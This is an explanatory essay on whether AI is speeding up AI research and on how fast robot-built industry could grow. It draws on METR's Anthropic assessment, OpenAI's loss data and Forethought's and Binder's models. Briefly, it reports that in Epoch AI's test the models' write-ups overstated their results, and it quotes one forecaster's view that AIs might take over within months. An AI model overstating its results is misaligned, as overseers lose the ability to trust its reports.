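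The models' predictions of powerful AI are better supported than their predictions of a fast takeoff. In late 2025, leading AI companies had annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project admits this calculation is slightly silly, since earlier technology industries all stopped growing so fast. But it gives a date for powerful AI in the early 2030s without assuming any feedback loop. There is no comparable trend for estimating how long it takes to get from an SAR to ASI.

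Forecasters' past results also don't test their ability to predict an intelligence explosion, because they don't include one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are still a reason to take short timelines seriously.

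### Where forecasters disagreed in late 2026

Several well-known observers moved towards earlier dates after METR's estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued that takeoff would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

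Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that the evidence strongly suggested AIs would soon automate AI research, but only moderately supported the conclusion that progress would then keep accelerating. More capable AIs had provided much more research labour than Davidson expected, and this labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute. That rules out the most pessimistic views about compute. It doesn't show what happens at ten or a hundred times the pace, where a shortage was always more plausible, or whether the best algorithms need ever larger training runs.

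In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli also questions the next step, from an SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Reaching TED-AI may depend on collecting data in other fields, and a faster AI company doesn't necessarily get that data any faster. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as one more milestone that better AI research will reach. Tadepalli also thinks that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more compute for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up without any extra contribution from AI.

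In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo and Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel gives Erdil's figure as around 20%, while Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years.

Erdil's main doubt is about the software-only loop. To cause an explosion, the loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements and produce something like ten years of progress in six months, all with the same chips and a roughly fixed amount of data beyond what AIs generate. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would.

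Kokotajlo considered it slightly more likely than not that AIs would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate a lot afterwards, so that weaknesses such as needing far more data than humans do would disappear fairly quickly. Erdil, by contrast, sees data as one of the reasons the feedback loop might stall.

The forecasters agreed more about the near future than about the explosion. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but Erdil expected that by the end of 2027 AIs would beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

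## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research already, but it is hard to tell by how much. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Other measures differ widely. Anthropic's engineers each contribute more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. But AIs working on their own to match a recent training method developed by humans achieved at most 15% of its benefit.

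### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

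The team first checked whether progress had sped up, using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen about 29 points a year, up from about 15 between March 2024 and October 2025. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast" after also considering evidence they could not publish, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

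The second question was how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though this is a subjective guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

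Arithmetic on METR's two numbers reproduces the 1.7-fold AI effect that Lifland and colleagues calculated. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling in the multiplicative sense, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. If AI instead supplies 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measured 1.9, its effect is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The first method gives an AI effect of 1.23 with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and 2.4 with 3.

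### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster.

The redactions prevent readers from examining the reasons for the 80% figure, though they can still examine the benchmark trend. The 80% figure matters more for judging whether there is a feedback loop, because a speedup that comes from hiring well is not part of one.

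Anthropic's public statements were also less informative than its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

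This distinction matters because a factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

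The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic itself had estimated at least 1.5 times in the document that accompanied its model Opus 5.5.

### Could something else explain the speed-up?

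The apparent acceleration could instead be a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models were much better than their predecessors, and a large improvement near the end of a short series looks like a steeper trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Mowshowitz thinks this reading was still valid for the public models alone but fails once METR's data on unreleased models are included.

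The jump at Mythos may still explain part of the change. A LessWrong user redrew METR's chart with that jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and this fits about as well by eye (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The acceleration would then be real but smaller than METR's 1.9.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was late to a gain OpenAI had already made. Around late 2024, OpenAI began using far more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, to train models that reason at length. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong page, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast at that time and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, since the agents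 of 2024 weren't good enough, so they may not explain Anthropic's either.

This is a serious objection to the public evidence. It also fits METR's finding that the speed-up is only 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from every developer. METR suggests two other explanations for that result. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The timing slightly weakens the objection, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the trend changed. But expanding the new kind of training may have taken that long.

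Reinforcement learning could also make progress look broader than it is. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was an index built from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not trained their models much for such conditions. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train on.

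### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works backwards through the steps:

1. Compute is growing at about its old rate, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. They need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times faster. With compute and algorithms contributing equally, the earlier formula (1 + *m*) / 2 gives exactly 3.
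2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and substitute for each other moderately well, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty in the first step, Cotra squares a range of 2 to 3 and gets 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after a year at the new pace researchers need more help than they did at the start. This raises the estimate to perhaps 10.

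A tenfold uplift of this kind means each researcher does everything ten times faster, which is worth much more than ten times the staff. The result depends heavily on the second step. Tripling the pace of algorithms takes 9 times the labour at an elasticity of 1, but about 12 times at 0.83 and 23 times at 0.71.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, reporting that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are rough. Staff voted by adding emoji to a message, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

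### Why code and self-reports overstate the effect

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) gives newer figures from the company's securities filing: Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Even if the two reports count code somewhat differently, code volume has grown far more than anything METR measured in the models.

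Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Additional code is also less valuable when code is easier to produce. An engineer who used to spend a day on an important fix can now also have AI write ten analysis tools, none of which would have been worth a day's work. People also still have to choose the experiments and wait for chips to run them.

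Large increases in code can still be evidence of a real gain in productivity. In METR's research *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else is 1, eight times the code makes the researcher 8^(1/3) = 2 times as productive, and 45 times the code makes the researcher about 3.6 times as productive.

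Anthropic also measures the share of research work that Claude leads. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, researchers would get only 1.35 times as much done. A speed-up anywhere near tenfold would therefore have to come mainly from the work that people still lead, with Claude's help.

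Self-reports of AI speedups have a poor record. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

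That trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, February 2026) describes a follow-up. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many programmers kept the tasks they least wanted to do without AI out of the study. By then the best tools had become hard to test in this way, since people who rely on them don't want to be assigned to work without them.

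The more lasting lesson of the first trial is how far programmers' beliefs differed from the measurements. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same proportion would reduce the figure of 12 reported at Anthropic to 8, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

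The estimates for Anthropic in 2026 differ so much because they measure different stages of the same process:

| What increased | How many times | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | over 45 | Anthropic's filing |
| Staff's speed at their own work | about 12 | Slack polls |
| Research labour needed to double overall progress | about 10 | Cotra's calculation |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 2.5 to 3 | Cotra's calculation |
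| Pace of overall progress | about 2 | METR's estimate |

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Evidence from a second company came in late November, when OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI reports it as the logarithm of *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for each next word fragment. Loss remains useful even after models get every question on a benchmark right.

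*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

Loss leaves out gains made after pretraining, including those from reinforcement learning, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that OpenAI's models are getting better seven times faster. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 barely improved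 on GPT-4's loss despite almost three years of obvious progress. The old trend in loss was slow partly because OpenAI was making gains that loss does not measure.

The acceleration might also be a one-off recovery. LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president had publicly described the model that arrived around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Ordinary human work, rather than AI, would then explain most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI used a small set of test data, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

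OpenAI's loss departs from its trend, but two broader capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing many words before they answer, so a better prediction of the next word need not improve the final answer by as much. In early December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with the same warning that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

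The loss data are good evidence that pretraining has started improving quickly again, but weak evidence of why, because a chart of loss looks the same whether people or AIs found the better methods.

### Can AIs do the research by themselves?

AI models have done poorly in direct tests of autonomous research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still did not fully solve the task.

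Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). AI agents tackled two questions from human scientists' unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected the results on both questions.

These are small tests, with one method and two questions. AI companies can also spend far more on each problem than Epoch AI did, and they have better models than they release. But METR, working inside Anthropic, similarly concluded that AIs could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

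All of this is consistent with a doubling of progress. A scientist with an AI can work much faster than a scientist alone if the scientist chooses the question, the AI writes the code in minutes, and the scientist notices when the result looks wrong, even though the AI would fail if it had to do the whole project. *AI 2027* assumes the same division between engineering and research taste for early 2027, when each human researcher manages a team of AIs.

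The failures matter more for what happens next. In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups overstated their results. A supervisor can correct that in a single project, but if a company let thousands of AIs build on each other's findings, they would build on the mistakes too. METR's *Notes* describe a similar problem in coding, where human maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated checks.

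### Is reality ahead of AI 2027 or behind it?

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. But in November they and their colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

The first figure averages very different results. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's results, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they predicted, but its valuation was well below their prediction. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the forecasters' model, or 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The figure also depends on the method of averaging, since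 averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75% even for the original data.

Both claims can be true because the grading measures how far AI had come, while the November claim is about how much AI was speeding up its own progress. At 75% of the predicted pace, the 18 months from April 2025 to October 2026 would cover only about 13.5 months of the scenario, leaving reality four and a half months behind. Progress could still be faster than the scenario predicted by the end of that period. The grading also covers the whole industry, whereas the November claim is based on one company.

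The two are still in some tension, because the grading also covered AI's effect on research. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the scenario, in early 2025. If AI's effect on research was then about eight months behind the scenario and is now five months ahead, it grew as much in eleven months as the scenario had it growing in about two years. Part of that growth is probably real, since the models improved greatly in 2026, but part may come from the change of method, because the first figure is the forecasters' own judgement and the second is METR's estimate.

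The five-month lead is uncertain. By the formula (1 + *m*) / 2, an overall effect of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4 on algorithmic progress. In the story, OpenBrain passes that level by January 2027, when Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3. By this rougher calculation, Anthropic is only a month or two ahead. With METR's lower estimate of 1.3, it would be well behind.

### Telling a lasting loop from a one-off gain

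One year of faster progress could come from either a one-time boost or a feedback loop. If AI tools made every researcher ten times faster in 2026 and then stopped improving, progress would jump to a faster pace and gradually fall back towards its old one, because ideas get harder to find and the extra labour would no longer be growing. In a feedback loop, better models provide more help each year, so the pace holds up or keeps rising.

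The next year should separate them better. Starting from METR's trend of about 29 AECI points a year, the cases differ by more than the uncertainty in a single model's score:

| What happens from October 2026 | Points gained by October 2027 |
|---|---|
| Pace falls straight back to the old rate | about 15 |
| Pace stays at twice the old rate | about 29 |
| Pace steadily doubles again over the year | about 42 |

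In the middle case, AI's help would already be growing because, as in Cotra's third step, a company whose hiring and compute grow at a roughly normal rate needs more and more help from AI just to maintain a doubled pace. But this would not mean that progress was about to explode.

Comparing companies would help test nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic sped up because it expanded reinforcement learning late. If that is right, OpenAI should not get a second acceleration in capability from coding agents. If AI research help is the cause, every company with similar models should speed up, perhaps after a delay while staff learn to use them. The timing inside each company would also help, and METR could see some of it because Anthropic recorded when most employees got access to each model.

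Better results on autonomous research would be stronger evidence of a lasting feedback loop than more code or larger self-reported speedups. Epoch AI could repeat its test with newer methods that the models have not seen. An AI that went from recovering 15% of a human method's gain to finding a better method would have acquired some of the research taste that later stages of a takeoff need. If scores on such tests stayed low while code output kept multiplying, the need for human judgement would increasingly limit the pace of research.

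The measurements may not stay good enough to show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, so its models can improve without scoring much higher, and a slowdown in the index could reflect the benchmarks' limits rather than slower progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Companies' internal records of how much compute and labour each improvement took would be more useful, but Anthropic redacted details of that kind.

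## How could factories and robots build more factories and robots?

An AI company can use a better model on its existing chips as soon as training ends, but a better factory design adds no output until someone builds the factory. The industrial half of a fast takeoff therefore depends on how quickly machines can make more machines.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe as a rough research note, divides the process into three stages:

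1. **AI-directed human labour.** AIs plan production and tell people what to do with their hands. Physical output rises about tenfold and then levels off.
2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots take over the manual work, including the work of building more robots and factories. Their number doubles about once a year at first.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build larger things and copy themselves within days or weeks.

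*AI 2027* places the first stage in 2028, when people in the special economic zones take instructions from a superintelligence. By the end of that year, the scenario is well into the robot factory stage. In practice the stages would overlap, because companies would replace workers with robots one task at a time.

### Why industry starts later and grows more slowly

Forethought expects AIs to automate AI research before factory work, because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks and takes place on computers. Documents, meeting notes and screen recordings also show how people do it, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect.

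The industrial loop would also run more slowly once it started. The computing power of chips per dollar doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The range is wide partly because Goldman Sachs forecast that robot costs would fall by 15–20% a year, then estimated that they had fallen by 40%.

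Copying takes longer too, since the inventor of a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to make millions of them.

The delay between the intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion could be shorter if companies deploy many machines before AI reaches human level. A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion* gives the example of Tesla, which has already built many cars whose software isn't good enough to drive them. A much better AI could use such machines at once, though building the next million would take as long as before.

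### What people could do with AI instructions

Forethought reaches its tenfold gain by multiplying three factors, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, and rounding down:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | In mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
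| More manual workers | 2 | An assumption that office workers move into manual jobs |

The factor for individual workers has the most direct evidence. It still depends on an average worker, guided through an earpiece, roughly matching the best one in a thousand, but instructions can't supply strength or years of practice. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim objects that the best workers might be much further above average than a bell curve implies, which would make the possible gain larger. Benjamin Todd replies that studies usually find bell curves, except in fairly elite knowledge work.

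The factor of 3 for firms is less well supported. Binder estimates a much lower figure in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of technical posts. In American manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could plausibly fix, such as management and worker education. Closing that part of the gap would raise output by roughly 15%, compared with the 200% increase implied by a factor of 3. Good firms also tend to employ good workers, so multiplying the first two factors probably counts some of the same advantage twice.

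The last factor requires the manual workforce to double. Another reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many people who lost office jobs might prefer to live on benefits.

With the lowest figures from Forethought's studies and no new workers, the gain is 1.6 × 1.7 = 2.7. With the highest figures, it is 1.9 × 3.7 × 2 = 14. Even a 14-fold gain is fewer than four doublings, and it would need far more steel, electricity and machinery as well as better instructions. After that, people can't work any faster. This stage matters mainly because people could build the first few million robots before robots can build more robots.

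### How to calculate a doubling time

Once robots do the work, growth depends on how much new equipment the existing equipment can make. Let *K* be the value of all the machines, buildings and robots, and *Y* the value they add in a year. A share *s* of that output goes into equipment, and a share δ of the equipment wears out each year. Then:

growth rate = *sY*/*K* − δ

doubling time ≈ ln 2 / (*sY*/*K* − δ), where ln 2 is about 0.69

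American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, according to the government figures that Forethought uses. *Y*/*K* is therefore 0.48. If 8% of the equipment wears out each year, the formula gives:

| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 16% | 4.3 years |
| 20% | 1.6% | 43 years |

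The bottom row is closest to the present, because people consume about four-fifths of what the American economy produces. Robot workers would remove the labour limit that Hanson describes and give investors a reason to move *s* towards its value in the top row. Most of the jump in growth comes from this change in *s*, which does not require better machines.

Forethought divides *K* by *Y*, which gives a doubling time of about two years. It then assumes that better management by AIs would make the equipment two to four times as productive, which shortens it to roughly a year or less.

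Its other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock, and calculates that it would pay for itself in six weeks.

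Neither figure is a doubling time, because today's price of a robot includes only a small charge for the use of a factory that will last for decades. An economy that doubles every year has to cover the full cost of a new factory within that year, along with the steel mills and power stations that supply it. Forethought therefore raises its estimate from five months to one or two years, then lowers it to about one year because AIs would replace expensive engineers and managers. The same note also gives the initial doubling time as "a few years", so the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

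### Binder's estimate from American industry

A single figure for capital treats a biscuit factory and a machine-tool factory as the same thing, although only one of them can help to build more factories. Binder avoids this by using the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out the method. If nobody consumes anything, everything the industries produce has one of three uses:

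*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the output of every industry. *Ax* is the materials and services that industries use up, such as the electricity used to make aluminium. *Dx* is the equipment that replaces what wears out. *B* is the amount of equipment each industry needs per unit of output, so *gBx* is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at the rate *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that gives the highest possible *g*.

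That mix looks very different from today's economy. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to about 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots make up only 1.4% of output in the self-reproducing economy, and data centres 0.5%.

The next table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds more realistic costs. It assumes that plants run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance.

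| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

The simple formula helps to check these results. Doubling every year means a continuous growth rate of 0.69 per year. If 8% of equipment wears out each year and all output goes into replacing and adding equipment, *Y*/*K* has to be 0.77, about 60% higher than in American manufacturing today. Longer operating hours and a mix of industries chosen for fast growth can plausibly explain the difference.

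Binder also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This fits if full reinvestment doubles output in ten months and the half is counted after replacing worn-out equipment. If the half must also cover replacements, the formula gives about 22 months.

### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

All these doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to shift to that mix without lowering living standards. Output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Output of electricity and other utilities, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes 2.4 years to double if plants run around the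 clock and new equipment works immediately. With realistic delays, it takes about four years. The next doubling takes roughly half as long.

A low rate of investment delays this growth surprisingly little. Suppose investors put a fixed share of national output each year into a small automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13%, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector soon grows mainly from its own output.

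Even in this favourable model, the economy becomes visibly larger only several years after capable robots arrive. In *AI 2027*, robots and factories fill large parts of the ocean about two years after superintelligence arrives.

### What the estimate leaves out

Binder's calculation assumes that AIs and robots can already replace every worker at a reasonable cost, so it can't show when an industrial explosion would start or how long the robots would take to develop.

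It could also miss a bottleneck in a product that the tables combine with others. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up every year, because they are extremely complex to make and have long lead times. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital even under pessimistic assumptions, but admits to not having studied the question in detail. Even a cheap part can stop production if nobody can make more of it.

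The estimate is too slow in other ways, because it keeps the production methods of 2017, which companies designed around expensive workers and low interest rates. An automated mine needs no offices, canteens or payroll department. A machine meant to last 30 years is a waste in an economy that doubles every year, because the machine will be a negligible part of the total by the time it is old. Older methods might also make sense again. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people and used less machinery per ton, so with very cheap robot labour it could reproduce itself faster than a modern mill. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, these changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology, though Binder is unsure about most of them.

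Several forecasters estimate a doubling time of about a year, but their estimates aren't independent. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the comparison of output with capital, and *AI 2027* refers readers to an earlier Forethought report on the subject.

### Closure

A factory that makes 95% of its own parts still can't reproduce without the other 5%. Engineers use *closure* to mean the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system makes.

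The classic example comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, which sketched an automated factory for the Moon. The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed", run on sunlight, dig up lunar soil and build a copy of itself in about a year. To do this, it had to be able to make every kind of part it contained, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. The study team expected some difficult parts, such as electronics and precision bearings, to come from Earth at first.

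Suppose the lunar factory can make 95% of its own parts by weight. Its first copy needs 5 tons of parts from Earth. The tenth doubling adds 51,200 tons and needs 2,560 tons of parts from Earth, so the deliveries have to grow as fast as the factory. If rockets can bring only 5 tons a year, the factory can add only 100 tons a year, however large it is, and its growth is linear instead of exponential.

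A robot economy on Earth would have an easier start because it could buy what it didn't make, as it does in *AI 2027*. Once it outgrew its suppliers, the parts it couldn't make itself would limit its growth. Weight is a poor guide to which parts these would be, since chips weigh almost nothing but come from one of the most complicated industries in the world.

The same reasoning applies to human labour. Binder points out that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one. Production can then grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it runs out of people. Binder expects AIs to have automated the remaining tasks by then. That expectation is plausible but unproven, since the last tasks would presumably be the hardest to automate.

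According to Forethought, robots would "replicate" through a large network of specialised factories that together make the parts for their own machines. Only the network as a whole would reproduce, since no single robot would build a copy of itself.

### Tanks, cars and fruit flies

To estimate how fast its robot economy grows, *AI 2027* uses three comparisons, which are not equally good evidence.

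Wartime production shows how fast industry can change what it makes. According to Epoch AI, American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before its Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, while growth in tank production rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year. During the surges, fighter output doubled every eight months and tank output every five and a half months. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but building that industry from almost nothing still took four years.

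Wartime production of planes and tanks, both complex products, did double in less than a year. But the surge came from redirecting existing factories, workers and steel, which a country can do only once, and the planes and tanks didn't build more factories. Wartime conversion is therefore evidence about how quickly the first million robots could be built, but weak evidence about the doublings that follow.

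The assumed speed of the conversion also goes beyond the evidence. An American car plant now takes 6 to 10 months to retool. Retooling five times as fast would take five to nine weeks. Superintelligent managers might remove many planning errors, but someone would still have to make and install the machines for the new production lines. Converting existing assets would also do little for the economy as a whole, since most are in use and many are houses. When the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows the planner to dismantle existing buildings and equipment for reuse, utilities double at most a few months sooner.

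A car factory can make its own weight in cars in less than a year. *AI 2027* estimates this from Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which produces 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. It estimates the factory's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor space. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons. The factory would therefore produce its own weight in cars in less than five months.

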